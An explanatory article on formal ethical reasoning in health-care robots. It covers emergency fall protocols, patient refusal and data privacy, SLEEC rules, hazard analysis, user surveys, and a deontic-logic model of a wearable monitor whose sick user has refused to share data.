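# Formal ethical reasoning in health-care robots: emergency protocols and data privacy

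## What care robots must decide, and what a formal model adds

Formal ethical reasoning in health-care robots is a branch of machine ethics, which studies and builds machines that take ethical considerations into account when choosing actions. Researchers write a formal model, which describes a robot's duties toward the person it looks after in a language with exact rules of meaning. A computer can use the model to work out what the duties require in a given situation, or to find a situation in which they conflict. Much of the work concerns two duties that can easily conflict, getting help to someone in danger and leaving that person in control of their own body, home and data.

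### The machines

An assistive robot helps a patient, an older person or a disabled person with daily life, therapy or monitoring. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, defines a robot as any movable machine with a physical body that performs tasks automatically or with some autonomy. It divides care robots roughly into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, while socially assistive robots talk with people or put them in touch with others.

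*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a robot called Robbie in the New Hampshire home of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Robbie rolls into the living room several times a day to ask whether he wants to exercise, and it reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. The model, Stretch 4, went on sale in May 2026 for nearly $30,000. It uses its own cameras and sensors, along with others around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. Its care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, already includes a conditional rule that the prompts to wash start only after Brian has entered the bathroom. Brenda now leaves her husband with the robot while she buys groceries, when it may be the only thing in the apartment that could notice an accident.

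University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes a routine the same research group had earlier planned for missed medicine. If a sensor by the pill bottle registers no movement, the robot speaks a reminder, and after a few failed attempts it alerts a caregiver elsewhere. The sensor reading is the same whether the patient forgot the pills or decided not to take them.

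A wearable robot is a powered device worn on the body, such as an exoskeleton. Wandercraft (2026) announced on August 11 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its self-balancing exoskeleton, Eve, for personal use by adults with spinal cord injuries who can work its remote control. Wearers may use it on level floors indoors and on adjoining surfaces such as patios. Kessler Foundation (2026), one of the trial sites, confirms that a specially trained companion must supervise. The wearer and companion train together for five two-hour sessions, which include emergency procedures. Emergency decisions are therefore left largely to a human who is present.

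Softer devices, built like garments or gloves, may come to need less supervision while sensing more. In *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics*, Natividad and Yeow (2026) list sensors for movement, load, muscle signals, heart activity and breathing, as well as less developed sensors for the surroundings. They also say the wearer must be able to understand the assistance, consent to it and override it.

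Smartwatches and other wearable monitors cannot lift anyone or fetch water, but many can place a call, which raises the same problem.

### A person on the floor

A person has fallen, or is ill, and a machine has detected it. The situation then has four variants:

- (a) The person agrees to a call for help.
- (b) The person refuses one.
- (c) The person cannot answer, perhaps because of unconsciousness or confusion.
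- (d) The person had earlier refused to share health data, and a call for help would disclose some.

An earlier refusal to share data can accompany any of the other three.

Some products already on sale have built-in rules for when to call for help and what data to share. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and lets the wearer call the emergency services or dismiss the alert. According to Apple, if the watch detects movement, it waits for a response and does not call automatically. If the wearer stays motionless for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown, with an alert that grows louder, and then calls. A recorded message reports the fall and gives the location. The wearer's Medical ID, a stored summary of health information, goes to the emergency services only if the wearer has already turned on sharing, and only in four countries.

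The Chinese care-home robot Xiaoli waits for a much shorter time, ten seconds rather than about ninety. It asks a fallen resident whether they need help and, if it gets no reply in that time, rings a preset emergency number, as a manager at its maker explains in 新华网's *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026), an article on the Xinhua news agency's website. The settings differ too. A needless alarm inside a care home may only send a member of staff down the corridor, while a needless call from a watch can send out an ambulance. Still, a marketing director at a care-technology company says in the same article that frequent false alarms from some devices add to the work of care-home staff.

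The ALMI project's research prototype is a mobile robot with an arm, designed to support a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a running example. The robot needed to be able to detect someone on the floor and call emergency support. International ethical guidelines then prompted the addition of a third ability, checking whether the user assents to the call, which makes the user's wishes an explicit part of the decision. Assent here means agreeing to a particular action at the time, and is weaker than the informed consent that the law may demand.

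### Principles that pull apart

Writers on care robots mostly borrow their principles from medical ethics. Beneficence is the duty to do good for the person, and non-maleficence is the duty to do no harm. Autonomy is the person's authority over their own life. Privacy concerns who may learn things about the person or enter their private space. Dignity is harder to define, but it includes physical and mental integrity and the claim to be treated as someone who matters rather than as a task.

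Suppose a woman has slipped in her bathroom, is conscious, and tells the robot to call nobody. Calling for help would serve beneficence but go against her autonomy. Non-maleficence gives reasons for and against calling, since hours on a cold floor can injure her, while an unwanted call may end in a forced door and a hospital stay she would have declined. Dignity does too, because strangers may find her undressed if the robot calls, but she may lie there until morning if it doesn't. The right choice depends heavily on whether her refusal expresses her own judgement. It may not if she hit her head, and the robot has only her voice and its sensors to go on. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, write that machines often have to carry out choices of this type, such as safety over autonomy, in conditions far from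 ideal.

The same principle can count both for and against a care robot. Leineweber and colleagues found privacy used both ways in the literature they reviewed. A robot that collects and transmits health data threatens privacy, but it has no personal interest in what it records and may intrude less than a human carer who helps with the same intimate tasks. Independence can also count both ways, since a robot can free people from reliance on others but make them reliant on a device that may break down.

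Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that not acting is also a decision with a moral dimension. They are responding to researchers who would avoid the difficulty by forbidding machines to act on their own wherever people disagree about what is right. If a robot stays silent in the bathroom, it does so because a designer made that choice months earlier, knowingly or not.

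Their survey also uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics written into its software, but its designers built it to be safe and reliable. An aircraft autopilot is the usual example. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical premises written into its program. The watch's countdown fits the implicit description. A robot with a rule about assent comes closer to the explicit one, and unlike the countdown, its program contains a statement of the moral judgement that an outsider can read and dispute.

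### The logic needed later

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Let *F* stand for "the user is on the floor" and *C* for "the robot calls for help". The implication *F → C*, read "if *F* then *C*", is false only when the user is on the floor and the robot does not call. When the user is not on the floor, the implication is true whatever the robot does, so a robot that calls for help constantly still satisfies it. Forbidding needless calls requires another rule, such as *C → F*. The sign ¬ means "not", so *¬C* is true when the robot does not call.

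A state specifies which propositions are true at one moment. The recurring case needs at least four propositions: the user is on the floor, the user has said yes, the user has said no, and the user has earlier refused to share health data. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 12 if the user cannot say yes and no at once. A person could check 12 states by hand, but adding ten yes-or-no facts about the room, the time of day and the robot's battery would raise the number to 12,288.

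Emergencies also unfold over time, so a model must represent sequences of events. For example, the robot detects a fall, asks a question five seconds later, hears no reply for ten seconds and then calls for help. Calinescu and colleagues distinguish events, which happen at an instant (a fall detected, an alarm sounding), from measures, values the robot reads when it needs them (whether the user assents, whether the user is busy).

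A property is a statement that is true or false of a whole sequence, such as "after every detected fall, either the robot calls within four minutes or the user refuses". A robot has the property if all its possible sequences satisfy it. One bad sequence therefore disproves the property, but even a thousand good laboratory trials cannot prove it, because the next trial may produce a bad sequence. The main reason to build a formal model is that a program can check every possible sequence in the model, which nobody can do with a real robot.

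### Making "respect privacy" exact

An engineer cannot program the guideline "respect privacy" because it doesn't specify which events count as a breach. A team whose robot never sends data out of the home and a team whose robot streams encrypted video of the living room to a nurse could both claim to follow it, and no test could prove either wrong. Calinescu and colleagues make the same criticism of high-level ethical frameworks in general. They propose choosing a practical stand-in for each principle and tying it to something the robot can sense or do. For example, assent stands in for autonomy, and the robot detects assent through speech recognition.

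A privacy rule has to specify which data it covers, who may receive them and in what circumstances. Natividad and Yeow distinguish the raw signals from a sensor, the conditions that software infers from them (such as fatigue or a worsening impairment), and the routines and places that long-term use reveals. This distinction matters in an emergency because a robot could withhold every heart-rate reading and still, by calling for help, disclose that its user has collapsed.

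Let *D* be "the user has refused to share health data" and *S* be "the robot sends health data to someone outside the home". A tester can check the rule *D → ¬S* by recording a refusal, staging a fall and inspecting the outgoing messages. But the tester must first know whether "the user has fallen" is itself health data, which the vague guideline left undecided. If it is, the robot may not call for help in variant (d). If it is not, the robot may call but may not pass on the medication list. Apple roughly chose the second option, since the watch's automatic call always reports the fall but shares the Medical ID only with prior permission.

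*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an everyday example for a health-care robot. When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. If the user is highly distressed, however, the robot opens them anyway. This is a SLEEC rule, a "when this happens, do that, unless" rule drawn from social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Each "unless" part is an exception clause. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these clauses give principles like dignity, autonomy and privacy more or less priority depending on context. In the curtain rule, somebody ranked relief of severe distress above the risk that a neighbour sees in, and a reader who disagrees can point to the exact clause. The robot also needs some way to tell that the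 user is undressed, and if it uses a camera, the rule protects one kind of privacy at the expense of another.

A precisely worded rule can still leave a case undecided. Under the ALMI rule for falls, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. Assent is a yes-or-no measure, and how the software sets it determines whether the robot calls for the person in variant (c). If the software sets it to "yes" only on hearing agreement, an unconscious user counts as not assenting and the rule forbids the call. If the software sets it to "no" only on hearing a refusal, silence leads to a call.

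### Right, consistent, obeyed

The idea of an "ethical robot" raises three separate questions: whether its rules are the right ones, whether they are consistent, and whether the robot obeys them. Discussions tend to conflate these questions, but each needs different evidence, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

Consistency is the most mechanical of the three. A set of rules is consistent here if the robot can satisfy all of them in every situation that can arise. Suppose the rules are *F → C* (call if the user is on the floor) and *D → ¬S* (send no health data after a refusal), and that a call always discloses health data (*C → S*). When *F* and *D* are both true, the first rule requires a call, which sends health data that the second rule forbids sending, so the robot cannot satisfy both. A computer can find this contradiction from the formulas alone,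 but removing it requires a judgement about which rule should take priority.

Checking whether a robot obeys the rules means comparing them with its design. Engineers call this conformance: no behaviour the design allows breaks a rule. The check is only as good as the link between the propositions and the world. Apple, for example, warns that its watch cannot detect all falls and may mistake high-impact activity for a fall. A proof that a robot always calls within four minutes of the event "fall detected" is useful, but it doesn't help a user whose fall never triggers that event.

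Logic cannot establish whether the rules are right. The single rule "never call anyone" is consistent, and a robot without a telephone always obeys it, but that doesn't make it a good rule for emergencies. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form that standard reasoning software can process, but its ethical statement still requires a comprehensive ethical review of the entire system. Surveys of patients and carers provide part of the evidence for judging the rules. Calinescu and colleagues propose that ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users draw up the rules together. The group would change the robot's abilities if a rule requires one it lacks or if an ability is itself objectionable. If the group cannot reach a stable combination of abilities and rules, development would stop.

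## Where the rules come from, and whether people accept them

Somebody has to write a care robot's rules before anyone can check them. A panel of experts and users can derive them from general principles, or researchers can ask patients, carers and the public what they would accept from a robot.

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-stage method for a panel. It illustrates the method with the curtain rule, for a robot that helps someone dress at home and monitors their well-being. A rule about falls can go through the same stages for the same robot.

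### Deriving a rule about falls

The panel should include users, carers, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. It starts by choosing the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. Townsend and colleagues begin with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice). They add principles from laws, professional codes, AI guidelines and the customs of the user's community. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation. When someone falls, the relevant principles are mainly beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy.

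In the second stage, the engineers list what the robot can sense and do. The dressing robot's cameras estimate the user's posture, and a smartwatch detects falls. The user can answer yes or no through speech recognition or a touch screen, and a link to a remote support team carries voice or video.

The panel also needs a proxy, something it can measure, for each principle. Assent is the proxy for autonomy, as in the ALMI project, but privacy needs two proxies, one for whether anybody can see the user undressed and one for who receives their data. The panel also divides harm into physical and psychological. It then links each proxy to the abilities that could affect it and uses these links to draft rules. For example, linking physical harm to the watch and the support line leads to a first draft of a rule that the robot calls the support team by video when the watch detects a fall.

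In the third stage, the panel looks for ways the draft could damage a principle. This draft has at least three faults. The robot never asks the user, the video may show them undressed, and the call gives the support team information about their health.

The fourth stage deals with conflicts between principles. Better design removes some of them. For example, Townsend and colleagues include voice-only calls so that a user can get help without being seen undressed. Design can't remove the conflict that a refusal creates, so the panel has to decide which principle matters more in that situation and write its decision as an exception clause.

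In the last stage, the panel labels each clause by type (legal or social, for instance), notes which principles it helps or harms, and grades the effect as low, moderate or high. The rule then goes back to the third stage, because an exception can do harm of its own. The fall rule might develop like this:

| Pass | Rule or added clause | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When the watch detects a fall, call the support team by video | Physical health | Autonomy, both kinds of privacy |
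| 2 | Unless the user is undressed: call by voice only | Bodily privacy | The support team cannot see an injury |
| 3 | Unless the user refuses: do not call | Autonomy, data privacy | Physical health, possibly severe |
| 4 | Unless the refusal makes no sense, or the user does not answer: call | Physical health | Autonomy, if the robot misjudges slurred speech |

The fourth row requires judging whether an answer makes sense, an ability that is not on the engineers' list. The panel would have to request it or accept a cruder test. For a user who had earlier refused to share health data, a further pass could limit the call to saying that the user fell and where. The ALMI rule that Calinescu and colleagues give roughly matches the third row, with a time limit on the ban.

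Townsend and colleagues do not expect anyone to finish the list of exceptions, because a principle with every exception built in would be too long to learn or use. The panel stops when it judges that another pass would add no confidence. A tired or like-minded panel will probably stop too early. In their view, discussion makes the rules more legitimate, but it can also expose deeper disagreements, and people may have to live with some of them. For example, a panel could follow every stage and still disagree about the third row.

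### What happened when people tried it

The method has had some use since. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes nine rules derived this way for a humanoid robot in a diabetes rehabilitation centre. The rules do not cover the worst emergencies, because the researchers left severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, turn values into SLEEC rules for a network of medical body sensors. They start by writing the values as goals alongside the system's technical goals, so that engineers can negotiate conflicts early.

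*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes software for checking such rules and reports a study in which eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist and two engineers, wrote rules in a formal language. The participants found the work slow and difficult, and when the software reported a problem, they often had to guess its source.

More thorough panels also produce more rules to check. In an experiment in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), systematic elicitation produced 57 requirements, which were too many to validate by hand, and many were redundant or conflicting. When the process included software checks, participants resolved all the faults the checks found. This took three rounds on average and at least twice as long. A hospital that wants a well-checked rule set should therefore plan for several rounds with busy people.

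### Looking for ethical hazards

The third stage relies on participants to imagine what could go wrong. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to do this, adapted from a technique safety engineers use to find physical hazards. Participants take each of a robot's functions and ask what would happen if it departed from the user's expectations, using seven guide words as prompts: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition, and never. For example, "late" might prompt the question "what if the robot did this later than the user expects?" Participants can ask similar questions about the robot's appearance or degree of autonomy.

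Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. They assumed that Ari would remind the user to take medicine, offer a video call to a relative if the user seemed lonely, and suggest stretching exercises after a period without movement. They had time to analyse only the video calls, the exercises and Ari's physical design.

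They recorded 21 hazards, counting some more than once because they arose under more than one function. Several were predictable, such as a user forgetting that Ari is watching their face. Others took longer to find, such as the risk that a user might come to prefer Ari's apparent concern to human company, or treat its exercise advice as medically authoritative. Two were missing from BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics. In one, Ari repeatedly suggests that the user is lonely, until they begin to doubt their own feelings. The same could happen after a fall, if a robot keeps asking "are you sure?" until the user gives up a sound refusal. The other new hazard was that Ari might change what the user associates with socialising by presenting it as a remedy for feeling bad.

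The five participants were the paper's five authors, who acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether patients or carers would find the prompts useful. The recorded hazards also came only from the prompts "more", "less" and "opposite", although "late" and "never" matter most for an emergency protocol. Applied to the fall rule, "never" could reveal a case where the robot mistakes a mumble for a refusal and doesn't call for help, while the user lies waiting because they assume it always calls.

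### What people say they would accept

Robot ethicists often use refusal of medicine as a test case. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems introduced Annie, an elderly woman at home who refuses her medicine, and asked readers what her robot should be allowed to do. They said in advance that broad agreement would suggest that people could design a robot with agreed ethical behaviour. If answers varied widely, that would suggest that ethical behaviour is a matter of opinion, and that users might have to adjust their robots before use.

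The researchers later recruited respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. 304 people finished, and the researchers kept responses from 223, all apparently in the United States, with a median age of 34. Respondents considered twelve actions. Six concerned privacy, from doing nothing to texting people on a list that Annie could not change. The other six concerned autonomy, from accepting her decision to restraining her and giving the medicine by force. For each action, respondents said whether it was permissible if Annie would otherwise develop a given condition. The eight conditions ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia, and none was fatal.

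On about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents agreed. The researchers drew five rules from the answers:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain a patient.
- It should not simply do nothing if the patient would develop acute schizophrenia.
- For the three most severe conditions, it should record the refusal and tell a doctor or a trusted person.
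- For the four least severe conditions, it should not constrain the patient's autonomy.

Respondents disagreed about minor privacy violations for mild conditions and about the most invasive ones for severe conditions. They also ranked the actions by intrusiveness. Their agreement was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A designer who wants the robot to choose the least intrusive message therefore cannot count on users to agree on which one that is.

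Soares, Arriaga and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested a similar refusal with 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. Each read one of eight versions of a story set in 2035. Lena, a human nurse or a nursing robot, explains either the benefits of taking a medicine or the harms of not taking it to a patient with no cognitive problems. Lena then accepts the patient's refusal or insists that she take the medicine. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were:

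| Rating | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena rejects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the patient's refusal, but thought her slightly more competent and trustworthy when she overrode it. The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena had stressed the benefits of the medicine. Moral acceptance did not depend on whether Lena was a human or a robot, although participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30). In six earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, which Soares and colleagues summarise, however, people judged robots more harshly than humans for medicating a patient by force.

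Interviews give less precise results but let people explain their reasons. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied a planned robot that would take residents of a Swiss nursing home to therapy. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders for interviews and focus groups, and identified 22 values. All five groups said the robot should accept a resident's refusal to attend. Every group except the residents wanted it to try persuasion first, and therapists wanted it to notify them of the refusal.

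There was less agreement once safety was at stake. Caregivers worried about residents who wanted to walk back from therapy alone, and one said that safety comes first then. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept the resident's decision and then tell the staff. That compromise works for therapy, but it fails for someone on the floor who says "don't tell anyone", because that person has refused to let the robot tell the staff. Caregivers also wanted an exception to confidentiality for information about residents' physical and psychological condition. Zhong and Schmiedel would have the robot ask for consent before sharing it, which leaves open what the robot should do when a resident cannot answer.

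They also describe a study by Kim and colleagues that comes closer to the bathroom case, where an older person needs camera-based fall detection but wants privacy. Medical staff worried about dignity and thought the robot should stop filming as soon as the person asked, while caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. In response, the researchers developed software that analyses joint movements instead of storing camera data. This reduces the intrusion but doesn't settle what should happen if the person still says no.

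In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people with health-care experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or, as exoskeletons, assisted with walking. Exoskeletons got the highest ethical ratings, averaging 6.16 out of 7 in the United States and 6.45 in Mexico and Chile. They also got the lowest scores for intention to use, 4.34 and 3.55, though the differences between robots were small. Participants in Mexico and Chile often mentioned cost and unequal access, which may partly explain why people approved of a robot but did not plan to use one.

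In written answers, participants in both groups wanted humans to keep oversight. They also raised the issue of consent, especially for psychiatric patients, and asked who would be responsible for a malfunction. But the videos showed robots doing their normal work, so a designer cannot use high ratings for an exoskeleton that helps someone walk to decide whether it may report a fall against the wearer's wishes.

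### From "most people accept it" to "the robot should do it"

The survey asked which actions were permissible, so a respondent could permit both texting Annie's doctor and simply accepting Annie's decision. Even if 80% of respondents said a robot may text the doctor, it wouldn't follow that the robot should. To choose between the two actions, a designer needs a further judgement that the respondents didn't give.

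The answer also depends on what the survey measures. A company could cite the Lena study in favour of overriding patients if it wanted its robot to seem trustworthy, or against it if it cared about moral acceptance. Moral acceptance seems closer to the ethical question, but the data cannot establish that.

The people most likely to fall are poorly represented in these studies. Annie is elderly, but the oldest respondent in the survey about her was 67. Only 11.5% of participants in the Lena study said they had ever needed health-care assistance. Londoño and colleagues asked people who work in health care, and only five of the 23 people in the Swiss study lived in the home. Respondents may also have imagined different situations. The Annie researchers suspected this and expected more agreement about a real robot in a specific setting.

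Even a survey with a perfect sample can produce rules that contradict each other. Suppose respondents consider three statements: the robot must call after every fall; it must send no health data after a refusal; and news of a fall is health data. Three respondents each reject a different statement and accept the other two. Each respondent is consistent, and each statement wins a two-thirds majority. Yet a robot that followed all three majorities would have no permitted action when a user who had refused to share data fell. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Survey results therefore need the same consistency checks as any other set of rules.

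### Whether a majority can decide for a patient

There are still good reasons to survey users and their families, who notice problems that experts miss. All three relatives in the Swiss study, for example, objected to the robot having information about the residents' families, a risk to people who might never use the robot. Surveys are also cheap, and they can cover specific actions that a programmer can implement. People who must live with a robot's rules also have a fair claim to some say in them.

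The main objection is that only the patient can waive her right to refuse treatment. Soares and colleagues cite the International Council of Nurses' code of ethics, under which patients may refuse any treatment and nurses should respect their choice, while considering whether an impairment affects their capacity to decide. If a competent woman tells her robot not to call anyone, it is hard to see why the preferences of 223 strangers should count against her choice.

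One reply is that surveys can set limits on robots without taking anything from patients. The rule against restraint, for example, protects Annie whatever the majority thinks of her decision. But the rule about telling her doctor does take something from her, so this reply applies to only some of the survey's results.

Another reply is that even a strong right to refuse leaves some cases for others to decide. An unconscious user has neither agreed nor refused, and the robot must still either call for help or stay silent. If nobody knows what she would want, the wishes of people in similar circumstances are reasonable evidence. This seems right, but it supports relying on a survey that asks older people who live alone what they would want if they were unable to answer, and none of these studies includes one.

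Vanderelst and Willems suggest that users adjust the robot themselves, which answers the objection more fully. When setting up the robot, a user could say whether it should call for help if she falls and cannot speak, or if she refuses but sounds confused. She might answer differently once she is in pain, and a worried relative might push her towards one answer. Even so, her own earlier answer is better evidence of her wishes than a stranger's, so a survey result should be only the default until she answers.

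## Deontic logic: a wearable monitor whose sick user refuses to share data

A user's earlier answer can also make a machine's decision difficult. Suppose a patient tells a new wearable monitor never to share health data, and later falls seriously ill. *Supporting Ethical Decisions in Wearable Technology with Deontic Logic* (Zafeirakopoulos, Almpani and Stefaneas, 2022) describes this situation in six short formulas of deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

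Plain implications cannot describe a duty that someone breaks. For example, the rule *D → ¬S* means that after a refusal, the monitor sends no health data. If the monitor sends data anyway, the formula is false, but the model does not record that the monitor did wrong. Deontic logic represents duties separately from facts, so a model can contain both the duty and its breach.

### Obligation and the notions built from it

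The operator *OB* means "it is obligatory that", and four other notions can be defined in terms of it. In the table, ∧ means "and", and *p* stands for "the monitor shares the data".

| Status of *p* | Definition | Meaning for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | *OB p* | It must share |
| Permissible | *¬OB ¬p* | It has no duty to withhold |
| Impermissible | *OB ¬p* | It must withhold |
| Omissible | *¬OB p* | It has no duty to share |
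| Optional | *¬OB p ∧ ¬OB ¬p* | It may do either |

*OB p* and *¬p* can both be true. Together they describe a breach, whereas *p* and *¬p* together are a contradiction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the most cited and studied system is standard deontic logic. It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- **K:** *OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q)*. If "*p* implies *q*" is obligatory and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory.
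- **NC (no conflicts):** *OB p → ¬OB ¬p*. Nothing is obligatory if its opposite is.
- **Necessitation:** if logic alone proves a formula, that formula is obligatory. Logicians keep this rule mostly for convenience.

Logicians interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is ideal if everything obligatory happens in it, and *OB p* is true if *p* is true in every ideal world. The system requires at least one ideal world. NC follows because *p* and *¬p* cannot both be true in the same world.

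### The model and its three cases

The model uses *sick* for "the patient is very sick", *divulge* for "the monitor sends the patient's data to a health centre", and *nr* for "the patient faces no serious risk". It has two duties and four factual assumptions:

- *OB(nr)*: the patient ought to face no serious risk.
- *OB(divulge)* if the patient has agreed to share, or *OB(¬divulge)* if the patient has refused.
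- *sick ∧ ¬divulge → ¬nr*: a very sick patient whose data stay private is at serious risk.
- *divulge → nr*: a patient whose data reach the health centre is not.
- *¬sick → nr*: neither is a patient who is not very sick.
- *check → sick/¬sick*: a check finds the patient either very sick or not.

After a check, the monitor works out what would follow from each choice and looks for broken duties.

If the check finds that the patient is not very sick, *¬sick → nr* yields *nr*. The safety duty is then satisfied whatever the monitor does, so the monitor can follow the patient's wishes about the data.

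If the patient is very sick and has agreed to share, the monitor shares the data, because sharing yields *nr* and satisfies both duties, while withholding yields *¬nr* and breaks both. Zafeirakopoulos and colleagues add that the monitor would also share if the patient had no preference, to avoid the risk.

If the patient is very sick and has refused to share data, the monitor can only share it or withhold it. Sharing yields *nr* but breaks *OB(¬divulge)*. Withholding respects the refusal but yields *¬nr*, which breaks *OB(nr)*.

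| Patient | Duties broken by sharing | Duties broken by withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Not sick, agreed | None | *OB(divulge)* |
| Not sick, refused | *OB(¬divulge)* | None |
| Sick, agreed | None | *OB(nr)* and *OB(divulge)* |
| Sick, refused | *OB(¬divulge)* | *OB(nr)* |

In the first row, a monitor oddly does something wrong if it sends nothing while the patient is well, because the model turns agreement into a duty to share. People who agree to share data usually mean that the device may share it (*¬OB ¬divulge*). That weaker formula would be enough, since the safety duty already requires sharing when the patient is sick.

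### What the logic itself contributes

Zafeirakopoulos and colleagues hope that mathematical rules will leave "little room for grey areas and confusion". Their formulas make the assumptions easy to find and dispute. However, the paper states no axioms for *OB*, and its case analysis doesn't require any. The monitor applies ordinary implications to each option and compares the results with a list of two duties. A programmer could do the same with the table above.

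Standard deontic logic alone does not expose the clash in the third case, as a model with two worlds shows. In the actual world, the patient is sick and has refused to share. In the ideal world, the patient is well, the monitor sends nothing, and there is no serious risk. All the factual assumptions are true in both worlds, and *nr* and *¬divulge* are both true in the ideal one. So *OB(nr)*, *OB(¬divulge)* and *sick* are consistent, and no theorem prover could derive a contradiction from them.

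The system does derive the rather strange conclusion that the patient ought not to be sick, *OB(¬sick)*. This is a reasonable wish but useless as an instruction to a monitor. The three assumptions about risk imply that *nr* is true exactly when the patient is not sick or the monitor shares. If these assumptions hold in every ideal world, *OB(nr)* is equivalent to *OB(sick → divulge)*. By axiom K, this and *OB(¬divulge)* together give *OB(¬sick)*.

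The clash appears only when the model treats the sickness as settled, meaning that nothing anyone does now can prevent it. Write *□p* for "*p* is true in every world that is still possible", and count only these worlds as candidates for the ideal. Then:

1. *□sick*, because the patient is already ill.
2. *□(sick ∧ ¬divulge → ¬nr)*, because withholding is dangerous for a sick patient in every world still possible.
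3. Therefore *□(nr → divulge)*: the patient can be safe only if the monitor shares.
4. *OB(nr)* then gives *OB(divulge)*.
5. The refusal gives *OB(¬divulge)*, and NC rules out having both.

Deleting NC would not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a system keeps K and necessitation, two opposite duties make everything obligatory. The monitor's duties to share and to withhold the data would therefore imply unrelated duties, such as calling the fire brigade. Some logics avoid this by giving up another principle, such as the step from two separate duties to a single duty to do both. They can describe the conflict without making everything obligatory, but the monitor still needs a ranking of the two duties to determine which one to break.

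### Duties that depend on circumstances

Standard deontic logic misses the conflict because it compares the patient's situation with a perfect one. According to *On Chisholm's paradox*, what we ought to do depends instead on the best world we can reach from this one. Logicians express this with a conditional obligation, *OB(q/p)*, read "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". The version that Bengt Hansson and David Lewis developed ranks worlds from better to worse, and *OB(q/p)* is true if *q* is true in all the best worlds where *p* is true.

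Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, trace the demand for this two-part operator to a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only when someone breaks another duty. A version for the monitor has four statements:

- The monitor ought not to share the data: *OB(¬divulge)*.
- It ought to be that if the monitor does not share, it does not notify the patient of any sharing: *OB(¬divulge → ¬notify)*.
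- If the monitor shares, it ought to notify the patient: *divulge → OB(notify)*.
- The monitor shares: *divulge*.

These rules are sensible for a device that might do wrong, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, because the first two yield *OB(¬notify)* and the last two yield *OB(notify)*. Rewriting the third as *OB(divulge → notify)* removes the contradiction, but the rule then adds nothing, because it follows from the ban on sharing alone. The same ban also implies *OB(divulge → publish)*, a "duty" to put the data on the internet if the monitor shares them.

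Real regulations contain duties of this kind. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) encodes an example from European data protection law, which requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. The example adds a customer agreement that requires them to keep lawfully processed data. If some data has been processed unlawfully, these rules are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that a theorem prover derives a contradiction from the same example within a few milliseconds. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds a similar structure in the AI Act, which requires providers to take corrective action only if a high-risk system fails to meet the Act's requirements.

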